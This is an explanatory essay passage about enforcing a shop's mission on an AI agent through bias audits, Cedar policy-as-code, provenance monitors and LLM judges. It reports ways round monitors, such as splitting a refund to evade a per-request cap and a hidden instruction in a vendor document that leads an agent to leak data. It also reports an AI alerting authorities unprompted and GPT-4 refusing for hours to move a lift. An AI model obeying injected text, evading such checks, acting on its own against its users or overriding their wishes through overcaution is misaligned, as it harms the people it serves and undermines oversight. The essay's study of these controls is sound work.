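A paired audit is an experiment. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved that a secret input interferes with an output exactly when changing the input, with everything else fixed, can change the output. They also proved that nobody can reliably detect this interference from outside without a model of the system, so they recommend controlled experiments and statistical tests. In a permutation test, for example, the shop would shuffle the labels "journalist" and "plumber" among the refunds many times and count how often the shuffled labels produced a gap at least as large as the real one.

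*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) suggests that the risk of mistaking chance for influence is considerable. Priest took 1,000 complaints about US financial companies and had two language models rewrite each one in 36 styles, meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social status. Three AI systems then chose a remedy for each version. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system.

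The average gaps between groups with different writing styles were real but never more than half a percentage point, and they slightly favoured older, college-educated and higher-status styles. In one system, style effects that held up across both sets of rewrites accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Much of the rest came from incidental differences in wording, including which model had done the rewriting. So if the shop finds that one journalist got a larger refund, it has found an inconsistency, but it has not yet shown that the customer's occupation caused it.

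The shop should therefore repeat some runs unchanged to measure how much refunds vary by chance. It must also make sure that only the occupation differs. When Priest had two other models check a sample of the rewrites, one judged that 3.3% had changed a fact that could affect the remedy, and the other judged that 11.7% had. This is easier for the shop, which can change one field in a copy of the customer's record and leave the complaint alone.

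Comparing several groups can make random variation look like bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage on profiles that differed only in the person's name. With six groups, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will on average be about 2.25 times the gap between two identical runs, even if the names have no effect, because six draws spread out more than two. In an earlier draft, the researchers mistook a ratio of about 2.4 for substantial bias. A shop comparing six occupations could make the same mistake.

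No number of clean pairs can prove that an agent complies. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, explain that a monitor can't know whether it has seen everything a system might do, so it can find violations of rules like noninterference but can't rule them out. Data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should collect only the data they need, is even harder to monitor because it can require proof that a piece of data would never affect the result. Even if old complaints made no difference to the last thousand refunds (action 3), they might affect the next one. Stucki and colleagues dealt with this by analysing the program's code as well as its runs, which would be much harder with a language model.

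### Keeping the fact from the agent

The theorem limits what monitors can detect, but the shop can also prevent the violation by withholding the customer's occupation from the agent. If the agent needs the full record for other work, the shop could run the agent again on a record without the occupation and base the refund on that second run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* identifies two drawbacks: the extra run and the loss of any benefit the withheld information would have brought.

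Telling the agent to ignore the occupation is weaker than removing it from the input. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) distinguishes between describing a boundary in the prompt and removing forbidden information before the model sees it. Compliance depends on the model's behavior while the information is visible, but once it is removed, the model would have to guess it.

An agent can often guess an occupation, for example when the journalist writes from a newspaper's email address or mentions an article in the complaint. Priest tested a broader form of withholding by having a model rewrite every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the gap between college-educated and high-school styles by 94% and the gap between high-status and low-status styles by 87%, and the system still responded almost as much to relevant facts. In another system, however,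 the same rewriting reversed slight gaps for age and education, so the previously favoured styles did slightly worse. A shop that removes occupations from its records would therefore need to repeat the paired audit afterwards.

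## Translating written policy into code

A monitor can enforce a refund limit only after someone has written it in a form a program can evaluate. According to P4, this step changes the meaning of a mission statement. One way to test that claim is to write a small policy and apply it to the shop's five actions.

### A policy in Cedar

Policy-as-code means writing rules in a formal language that a program evaluates the same way every time. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) open-sourced in 2023, is one such language for deciding who may do what. Each request has a principal (whoever is acting), an action, a resource (the thing acted on) and a context, which holds other details such as the amount of a refund. A policy consists of permit and forbid rules, and each rule can have conditions.

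Cedar denies a request unless a permit rule applies, and one matching forbid rule overrides any number of permits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* illustrates this with a rule that permits refunds under $500 and another that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order. Cedar denies a $600 refund because no rule permits it, and a $50 refund on day 91 because the second rule forbids it. The order of the rules does not affect the decision.

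AWS has checked the program that applies the rules unusually well. According to *Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control* (2023), the company's engineers proved safety and correctness properties of a formal model of the program, then tested that the real code behaves like the model. The shop can therefore be fairly confident that Cedar will apply whatever rules it is given.

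Here is a short policy for the order-support agent:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource is Order)
when { context.amount <= 200 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource is Order)
when { context.recipient == resource.ownerEmail };
```

The first rule permits refunds of up to £200. The second permits an email if the recipient's address matches the one on the order. The agent supplies the amount and the recipient, but the address on the order must come from the shop's database, where the agent cannot alter it.

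| Action | Decision under the policy | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunding £80 for a broken chair | Permit | Yes |
| 2. Emailing the customer an advertisement | Permit, because the recipient owns the order | No |
| 3. Reading old complaints before deciding on a refund | Deny, because no rule permits it | No, if the complaints bear on the refund |
| 4. Giving the courier the customer's phone number | Deny, because the courier does not own the order | No, if the courier needs the number |
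| 5. Refunding £120 to a journalist when others get £80 | Permit, because £120 is under the limit | No |

Only the first decision is clearly right, and the policy would also permit a refund for a chair that arrived intact.

The shop can repair some of this. It could permit emails to the courier's address, but the agent could then send the courier anything, including the customer's complaint history. It would do better to replace the free-text email tool with one tool that sends a return label and another that passes a phone number to the courier for a booked collection. The agent would then have no way to send an advertisement. Cedar rules can refer only to the actions and data fields that the shop's software provides, so redesigning the tools can achieve more than rewriting the rules. The drawback is that the agent could no longer write a customer an unusual but useful email.

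This kind of repair doesn't work for the other two actions. A rule that permits reading old complaints permits it whether the agent is looking for a recurring fault or for a reason to turn the customer away. The journalist's refund is wrong only when compared with someone else's, but Cedar evaluates each request separately (InfoQ, 2026). For the same reason, the agent could evade the £200 limit by making two refunds of £150. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) is about workflows like this, in which every step passes its check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy.

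### From a document to rules

Most organisations start with a long document in ordinary language, and researchers now use language models to translate such documents into code. The model has to extract rules from the text, match their words to tools and data fields, and generate the code. A solver can then check the code before people review it.

Language models can produce faulty rules when they translate written policy into code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to compile the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. NOMOS compares each candidate rule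 with the list of tools, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones for faults that would have stopped them working. A more powerful model also produced some faulty rules.

Matching words to data can go wrong less visibly. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets band members download a new album. If the software stores only a role for each user, "band member" becomes anyone with that role, and members of other bands can download the album too. Every later check uses the same data fields, so none can detect the mistake. If the software instead links each album to a band and each band to its members, the rule can pick out the right people. For the shop, "our customers" might become everyone with an account, or only the person who placed the order.

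Sentences can also combine in more than one way. "The producer may also download any track" could give the producer a separate right to download, or it could limit downloads to a band member who is also the producer. AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, addresses this by splitting the document into small requirements, which a person or another model approves one at a time. If the document leaves it unclear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the reviewer must decide.

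A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, can then find certain mistakes in the code. In AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds only to customers who are in both the Gold and the Platinum tier, so it can never apply. Another permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it always applies. A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. One of AWS's edits seems to add a restriction but permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old version would have blocked.

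Even after human review, a translation may differ from the original policy. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers three of the benchmark's policies with 45 rules, which a language model drafted and people corrected. The rules formalise only the part of each policy that tools can enforce, and two rules are stricter than the text.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) translates into a formula a retail rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card", so it doesn't check that the card already exists. Another rule lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the sample formula accepts only email. Both errors would be easy to correct, but the system guarantees that the agent's tool calls comply with its formulas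 even when a formula is wrong.

### What a solver proves

AutoCedar separates two questions: whether the code meets a formal target, and whether the target matches the document. It builds the target first, from the approved requirements. For each kind of request, the target has a floor, which is a set of requests that the policy must permit, and it may also have a ceiling, which is a set that the policy must stay within. A policy passes if

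floor ⊆ requests the policy permits ⊆ ceiling,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If a policy fails, the solver produces a counterexample, such as a producer downloading a track that is under embargo, and the language model tries again. Requests between the floor and the ceiling are ones the document leaves open, and the policy may permit or deny them.

Vatsa and colleagues first gave the system 221 tasks with ready-made formal targets, and it produced a passing policy for every one. Writing code to meet such a target therefore seems close to routine.

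They then tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements in ordinary language, for which they had separately compiled the correct policies. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the right requests in 178 cases (89%). When the same model wrote policies directly, it did so in 132 (66%). Three AutoCedar runs did not finish, and the other 19 produced wrong policies that passed the solver because the targets were wrong. In 17 of those 19 cases, the target required the policy to permit something that the correct policy denied, so most of the errors granted too much access.

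The 89% may be too high for real documents, because a language model wrote the 200 requirements from formal specifications, which made them unusually explicit. The researchers also tried 316 access requests drawn from real requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and health records. AutoCedar decided 268 correctly (85%), compared with 109 (34%) for direct generation. In 46 of its 48 failures, the problem was vocabulary rather than logic, because AutoCedar's data fields could not express the request. Inconsistent source documents caused some of these 46 failures.

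### Mutual entailment

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for correct translation called mutual entailment, which requires the text and the code to agree on whether to authorise an action in every state the deployed system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because something has to interpret the text first, and any automated interpreter will sometimes be wrong. Words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" are especially difficult because what they cover depends on context that formal policy languages cannot express.

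The paper suggests several ways to make the problem more manageable, all of which remain research problems. Developers could fix in advance what each term refers to, such as which websites count as trusted. They could restrict the wording of the text or the form of the code to make comparing the two more reliable. They could also look for translators with a known limit on how far the code can diverge from the text.

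No translator, however good, can write a Cedar policy such that the policy and the shop's mission statement entail each other. The mission statement doesn't determine whether to allow the courier's request, but Cedar returns permit or deny for every request, so the policy and the statement can't agree on that one. If P4 means that no translation preserves a mission statement exactly, then P4 follows from P2.

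But a translation can preserve every clear answer the sentence gives and add answers only where the sentence gives none. In AutoCedar's terms, the ordinary refund belongs in the floor, the advertisement lies outside the ceiling, and the courier's request falls between them. Settling that request in code resembles what Hart thought officials have to do in the penumbra of a rule. The damaging translations reverse a clear answer, as the two-rule policy did when it permitted the advertisement.

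### Coverage and block rates on MedAgentBench

A translation can also leave requirements out. One team used a language model to help write an 88-rule safety policy for MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records, and coded 23 of the rules by hand. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the policy into Cedar. They checked the result for errors and contradictions with Cedar's own tools, and used a second model to judge whether it matched the text. They report covering more of the 88 rules than the earlier team, but do not give a number.

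They then replayed recorded runs through the policy and counted how many it would have blocked.

| Recorded runs, using the benchmark's standard tools | All runs blocked | Runs blocked among those that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Tasks designed to provoke violations | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |

The policy blocked every run that tried to change a record, whether the task was ordinary or adversarial. A single rule forbidding all changes would have done the same. The figures show that the policy is strict but give no evidence that it can tell proper changes from improper ones. The study did not measure false positives.

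Some of the blocks might have been harmless in practice. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to obtain confirmation before changing a record. A live agent could respond to such a block by asking for confirmation, which isn't possible in a recorded run. The counts also cover more than the written policy, since 14 of the 29 blocking rules that fired came from the code of an existing server for the benchmark. A rule that the purpose must be patient care fired only twice, too few times to show whether code can enforce a purpose.

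An overly strict policy can weaken protection. Mondl and colleagues warn, based on their own field testing, that developers may turn a policy off altogether if it makes an agent much less useful. A shop whose policy blocks every courier request may be tempted to do the same.

### Guards on business tools

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM Research system designed for ordinary business policies. Before deployment, ToolGuard compiles a policy document into guard code for each tool. While the agent runs, the guard checks every call to its tool before the call goes ahead. The researchers tried ToolGuard on an airline benchmark and called the results encouraging but preliminary.

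Yu and colleagues point out a weakness in how ToolGuard checks its own code. A language model generates examples of compliance and violation, and the system revises each guard until it passes tests based on them. If the model misinterprets the policy, its examples may contain the same error.

Langflow, an agent-building platform that offers ToolGuard, recommends specific rules that a program can check using a tool's arguments or stored data. It advises against instructions such as "validate properly". By that standard, "help our customers resolve problems with their orders" is unsuitable, so someone at the shop would have to derive specific rules from it before translation into code could start.

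NOMOS does a similar job. Yu and colleagues measured its effect in more detail by counting how many of the agent's data-changing calls broke the policy.

| Domain | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

This is a large improvement, and each decision took only microseconds. However, the airline figure depends on how one reads the policy's requirement that users confirm changes. Without the gate, the violation rate is 66.3% if each change needs its own confirmation, but 36.8% if one confirmation can cover a batch.

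A precise rule can also block what the user plainly wanted. In a separate banking test, one rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. The rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

### Rules about where information came from

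A shop might let its agent email a courier but forbid it to include anything from another customer's record. To enforce this, a monitor needs a record of where the email's contents came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system built for such rules (called PCAS in the paper's first version). FORGE records each message, tool call and result, and links it to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before an action goes ahead, the monitor checks it against rules about the resulting graph.

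The rules are written in Datalog, a database language in which a definition can refer to itself. In the paper's main example, an agent summarises a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. One rule marks anything from an untrusted source as tainted, and another does the same for anything that depends on a tainted item. A similar pair of rules tracks secrets. A final rule denies any email to an outsider if the email is both tainted and dependent on a secret, so the monitor can stop the leak without recognising the hidden instruction.

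In five trials of a similar attack, an agent with only a written warning leaked the secret every time. With FORGE, the agent never leaked it and still completed the legitimate task every time. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions, adding FORGE to a simple prompt-based defence reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9% of runs, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, however, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with FORGE. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns an explanation, and the agent can try a different action.

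FORGE's graph links each of the language model's responses to every message in the model's context. It therefore shows everything that may have influenced an action, which is often much more than what actually influenced it. A rule against refunds that depend on the customer's occupation would block any refund made after the agent had read a record that included the occupation.

FORGE guarantees that actions its policy denies will not run, provided all relevant actions pass through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. The guarantee does not cover the translation of ordinary language into rules. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text, but they acknowledge that a translator can still omit or misrepresent a condition.

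### A commercial example: AgentCore Policy

Amazon sells this kind of enforcement as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature in March 2026 for thirteen regions. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which checks each one against the customer's policies and blocks any that they do not permit. The gateway hides tools that would always be blocked, so the agent does not try them. The gateway cannot control tools that the agent reaches by another route.

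Developers can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in English. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service turns an English description into candidate policies, checks them against the available tools, and uses automated reasoning to find policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. AWS reports that this makes the policies significantly more accurate, but it gives no figure. Vatsa and colleagues observe that these checks test for general faults and do not compare the code with each requirement. A limit of £2,000 could pass every check even if the shop had written £200.

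AgentCore also supports Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on earlier actions in the same session. A rule can require approval before a transfer, limit how often an action happens, or keep a running total. Such a rule would stop the agent from making two £150 refunds in one conversation. It would not reveal that a journalist had received more than a plumber, because the two refunds would normally happen in different sessions.

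AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a mode in which the service records what a policy would decide without enforcing it. A shop could run a new policy in this mode for a week and review the calls it would have blocked. This would expose mistakes like the authentication rule in NOMOS before they affected customers, but it would not prove the translation correct.

### Which parts of a mission survive

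Some words of the shop's mission translate much better than others.

| Words in the mission | What code can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "our customers" | Whether the recipient's address is the one on the order | Who counts when five flatmates share an account |
| "their orders" | Whether the refund refers to that customer's order | Very little |
| "problems" | Whether the customer chose "broken" from a list | Whether the chair is really broken |
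| "resolve" | Whether the agent offered a remedy before closing the ticket | Whether the remedy was adequate |
| "help" | Nothing directly | Whether the reply was of any use to the customer |

Rules about amounts, recipients and the order of steps can be translated accurately into code because the shop's software already records these as numbers, addresses and times. Such rules can prevent serious harm. In Voroshilov's simulation, for example, a short Cedar policy could have blocked every email to an ineligible contact if the firm's records had a reliable field for each condition of eligibility. But the description of the agent's job was too vague for any translator to derive those conditions from it, so someone at the firm would have had to add them.

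Code can enforce relevance only through substitutes. For example, the shop can restrict the agent to approved email templates, which blocks advertisements but also blocks helpful answers that nobody prepared. Good faith is harder to enforce, because honest and dishonest lookups of old complaints produce the same tool call. Rules that permit or forbid actions mostly cannot enforce helpfulness, because an agent that politely refused every refund would break none of them. Some systems let a rule use a language model to answer a narrow question about a text, but the answer then depends on the model's judgement.

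P4 is therefore true of the words that make the sentence a mission, but mostly false of the limits around them. The shop is then enforcing rules derived from its mission, which may be enough if it can trace each rule to the sentence or decision behind it. AutoCedar records these links, so when a reviewer finds a misread sentence, only that sentence and the rules that depend on it need another review.

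## Language models as judges of compliance with written principles

Code cannot directly check whether a reply helps a customer, but a language model can read the reply alongside the mission and judge whether the reply complies with it. The two doubts about such judges in P5 are that they make mistakes and that they disagree with one another. Disagreement matters even when nobody can say which judge is wrong, because if one model would let the agent give the courier a phone number (action 4) and another would block it, the outcome depends on which model the shop uses.

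### Training on principles and judging actions

A constitution is a written set of principles for a model's behaviour. Developers can use it to train the model or give it to a separate judge that checks what the model does.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers start with a model that follows even harmful instructions and collect its responses to harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each response against a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises the response. After several rounds, each with a new principle, the developers train a new model on the revisions. The new model writes pairs of responses, and a judge picks the one in each pair that better follows a random principle. The developers then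 use those preferences as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

This process shapes the model's dispositions. A model trained on a principle against pestering people will send fewer advertisements, but nothing checks each advertisement against the principle before the model sends it. A judge at run time can check each proposed tool call against the principle and block the advertisement. The shop can also reword the principle without retraining the model, and the change applies from the next call.

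Inconsistent judgements cause different problems in training and at run time. Training draws on many judgements, so inconsistent ones may partly cancel out, but what the model learns from them is hard to trace. Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities to users' seriously immoral conduct, though the company had not explicitly told it to. He et al. think a principle favouring responses "less risky for humanity in the long run" could encourage this kind of behaviour, but they accept that the link is hard to prove. At run time, each verdict decides one customer's case, so inconsistencies do not average out.

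### Five judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues (a different team from the one that built AttriGuard) measured how often five open-weight models disagreed as judges. They used two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and took 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Each judge answered yes or no to whether a response complied with a rule. The judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations, and the five most disputed rules to all 5,000.

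The researchers measured disagreement by Shannon entropy. If *p* is the share of judges who find that a response complies, the entropy is

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

It is 0 when the judges are unanimous and would be 1 if they divided equally, which five judges cannot do.

| Split among five judges | Calculation | Entropy | Chance that two of the judges, picked at random, disagree |
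|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | No disagreement | 0 | 0% |
| 4 to 1 | −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 3 to 2 | −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 | 0.97 | 60% |

Among five judges, a 4 to 1 split has about three quarters of the entropy of a 3 to 2 split. An average entropy of 0.36 could therefore mean that the judges were unanimous in half the conversations and split 4 to 1 in the other half.

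For 20 of the 56 rules, the panel was not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. On two rules, it was split in more than 85% of conversations. One required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Five judges deciding by coin toss would split about 94% of the time, so unanimity on these two rules was not much more common than it would be by chance.

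The figure for the 20 rules is less alarming than it sounds, because a conversation counts as a disagreement if even one of the five judges dissents. If each judge independently departed from the usual verdict only 13% of the time, half of all conversations would have a dissenter. On the other 36 rules, the judges were unanimous at least half the time.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues reworded Anthropic's rules. Anthropic had written them as comparisons, such as an instruction to choose the response that most encourages freedom and equality. The researchers turned them into requirements that a single response "must" meet. Most people could say which of two answers about spreadsheets is more respectful, but it is unclear whether either answer "recognizes" a right to equality. One judge might fail an answer for not mentioning equality, and another might pass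 it for not opposing it. The results are therefore better evidence about judges at run time, which must rule on a single act, than about the comparisons that Constitutional AI uses in training.

A mission statement can cause the same trouble. If a customer writes only to say thank you, the agent's friendly reply doesn't resolve a problem, so a strict judge might block it.

### A lean towards broad readings

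The researchers also tested how the judges read a rule by default. They ran each judge without guidance, then told it to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and then broadly, by its purpose. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one matched the judge's unguided verdict. On average, all five judges leaned towards the broad reading, though most read a few rules narrowly, including one against toxic and racist content.

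In an extreme case of broad reading from the same paper, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside, and it still refused to move the lift after sixteen hours, when one of them was crying.

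A judge that reads a prohibition broadly blocks more, but a mission statement gives permission, so a judge that reads it broadly allows more. Such a judge might accept a discount offer as a way of helping someone whose chair has broken. Participants in Hannikainen and colleagues' experiments tended to follow the wording instead. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that a model may read the mission more generously than the shop's own staff would.

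All five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and today's best models may agree more often. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, nine newer judges all blocked an obvious violation in every trial. This is encouraging for clear cases but provides little evidence about borderline ones.

### Telling the judges how to read

Courts have to apply unclear rules too, and lawyers have developed canons of interpretation to make the results more consistent. Under one canon, a text that lists some things implicitly excludes others. He and colleagues adapted ten canons from *Reading Law*, a 2012 book by the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner, and added the narrow and broad approaches. They put each of the twelve into the judges' prompt in turn and tested it on the five most disputed rules.

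On all five rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no guidance, but none of the twelve canons worked for every rule. Most helped with the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. For the rule about humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve did more harm than good because they split judges who had agreed. The researchers had picked these five rules because unguided judges disagreed about them most, so any guidance was more likely to look like an improvement.

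An interpretive canon can make judges more consistent without making them right. Suppose a customer can't see an order because they have forgotten their password. If the shop tells its judge to treat anything the mission doesn't mention as forbidden, the judge may block the agent from resetting the password. If the shop tells the judge to follow the mission's purpose, the judge will probably allow the reset. Either instruction could make several judges agree, so the shop still has to decide which result it wants.

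### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy changes the rule. In He and colleagues' system, a small language model proposes new wordings, and a larger one judges conversations under each wording twelve times, once for each way of reading. The system favours the wording that produces the least disagreement among the twelve verdicts. The researchers tried this on the five rules whose verdicts varied most with the way of reading, and tested the resulting wordings on the 5,000 conversations.

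| Original rule, shortened | Best revision, shortened | Average entropy before | Average entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
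| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but a rewrite optimized only for agreement can lose the rule's purpose. A version of the system that relied on prompts alone turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour. A second version, which used reinforcement learning and also rewarded small edits, stayed closer to the original wording. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and for the revisions in the table, most found no substantial change of meaning.

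Even so, three of the five revisions replace a duty with a prohibition. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether a conversation about spreadsheets meets the original rule to oppose torture, but it clearly meets the revised rule against promoting it. Much of the new agreement may come from ordinary conversations that now comply because they don't mention the subject.

The shop could get the same effect by changing its mission to "do not contact customers about anything except their orders". That rule would be easier for judges to apply, but it would drop the duty to help, as the translation into Cedar did.

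The improvement also comes from a single model applying each rule under twelve readings, and agreement across those readings may not carry over to other models. The panel disagreed on the equality rule in more than 85% of conversations, yet that rule was the most stable of all 56 when one model applied it under the different readings. A judge can therefore apply a rule consistently and still disagree with the other judges.

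### From a policy document to a prompt

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built a run-time judge for company agents and tested it against correct answers, which a study that measures only agreement does not need. Kholkar and Ahuja, who both work for the data storage company Pure Storage, used documents from two of its internal projects, a human resources agent and a security operations agent.

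One system starts from the design documents that developers already write. A language model finds sentences that set rules and sorts them into acceptable inputs, unacceptable inputs, acceptable outputs and unacceptable outputs. Another model checks the result, and the system attaches examples from the documents to each rule. It then writes the rules and examples into a prompt for a judge, which labels each input or output as inside or outside the agent's domain and gives a reason. By default, the software allows only what is inside. For a human resources agent, a request to update an address on the staff system is inside the domain, while a link to election news is outside it. Security engineers review the prompt before anyone uses it.

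The extraction step was weak. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the rules that security engineers had written for the human resources agent and 19% of those for the security agent. The other three models found fewer than 18% for either agent. The engineers deployed both extracted policies after minimal changes, but a reviewer reading a list of extracted rules can spot a wrong rule more easily than a missing one.

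The judges then classified 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each agent.

| Judge | Human resources: inputs | Human resources: outputs | Security: inputs | Security: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma-1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

With only 100 items in each test, GPT-4o's true accuracy could be about nine percentage points higher or lower than measured. Kholkar and Ahuja argue that accuracy around 70% is still useful in a first line of defence that passes ambiguous cases to people. Whether it is useful depends on which mistakes the judge makes, and the accuracy figures do not separate acceptable requests that it blocked from unacceptable ones that it allowed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the smallest judge had only about a billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to what the best current judges can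 do.

### Agreement and correctness

Several language models can agree that an action complies with a written principle and all be wrong. Suppose each of five models judges correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. But if they all learned the same misreading from similar training data, they will make the same mistakes, and the vote will be right only 80% of the time. Their verdicts will then be unanimous even when wrong, which may lead people to trust them more than they should.

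Judges can also disagree without either making a mistake. If P2 is true, the mission leaves the courier's request undecided even for someone who knows all the facts, so there is no correct verdict. Part of the disagreement in P5 therefore comes from the indeterminacy in P2, which should not count twice against enforceability.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a content moderation system in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. The shop could do the same with paraphrases of its mission, so its staff would see the courier's request but not every refund for a broken chair. The method misses borderline cases that the judge decides the same way under every paraphrase.

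### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for when a model picks one of several legitimate readings of a word and so bypasses the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule, but a yes or no from the model hides the ambiguity.

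People and institutions also routinely settle the meaning of ambiguous words, but the paper gives three reasons to worry more about models. They are cheap and always available, so one reading can spread across a huge number of decisions. Users tend to treat a fluent answer as final. Models also usually work without a procedure like a court's, which requires reasons that others can criticise or appeal against.

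The paper applies this objection to the study of 56 rules by He and colleagues, who treat disagreement among judges as noise to reduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement shows that reasonable people differ about what benefits humanity. They would be more worried if all the judges agreed, because that would create a false impression that only one reading exists.

One objection is that enforcement needs a single reading of the mission. While the courier waits, the monitor must either allow the email or block it. Customers with the same problem should also get the same answer, which is impossible if the mission's meaning changes from one complaint to the next. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose a single interpretation to be useful, so the dispute is mainly about who chooses it and whether anyone can see and challenge it.

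On that question, their objection is weaker against the shop than against the school district. A shop is entitled to decide what its own mission means, and whether "orders" includes gift cards doesn't need public debate. But the shop has not made that decision if it just asks a model to interpret the sentence and accepts the result. The interpretation comes from the company that trained the model, and it may change when the shop switches to a newer model. Customers also have a stake in some of these interpretations, as with the phone number, and may want to know why the shop decided as it did.

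### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The companies that build language models have had to decide how much of their own principles to write as rules. OpenAI publishes its principles for how its models should behave as the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec combines hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, with a larger set of defaults that they can override. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions covering risks such as catastrophes and direct physical harm.

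Instructions can conflict, so the Spec has a chain of command that ranks them by source. Constitutional AI, as He and colleagues describe it, has no comparable ranking. It picks one principle at a time, so one judgement may rest on a principle that favours being as helpful as possible and the next on a safety principle.

OpenAI also has a mission, to benefit humanity, but it deliberately does not instruct its models to pursue it. The Spec's opening section sets out the company's goals, which OpenAI wants models to consult only when it is unclear how to apply the rest of the Spec. Otherwise, the company argues, a model might decide for itself which instructions are good for society. Fuller thought a judge should use a rule's purpose in much the same way, to interpret the rule without replacing it. A shop that followed this example would give its agent specific instructions and have it consult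 the mission statement only when those instructions are unclear.

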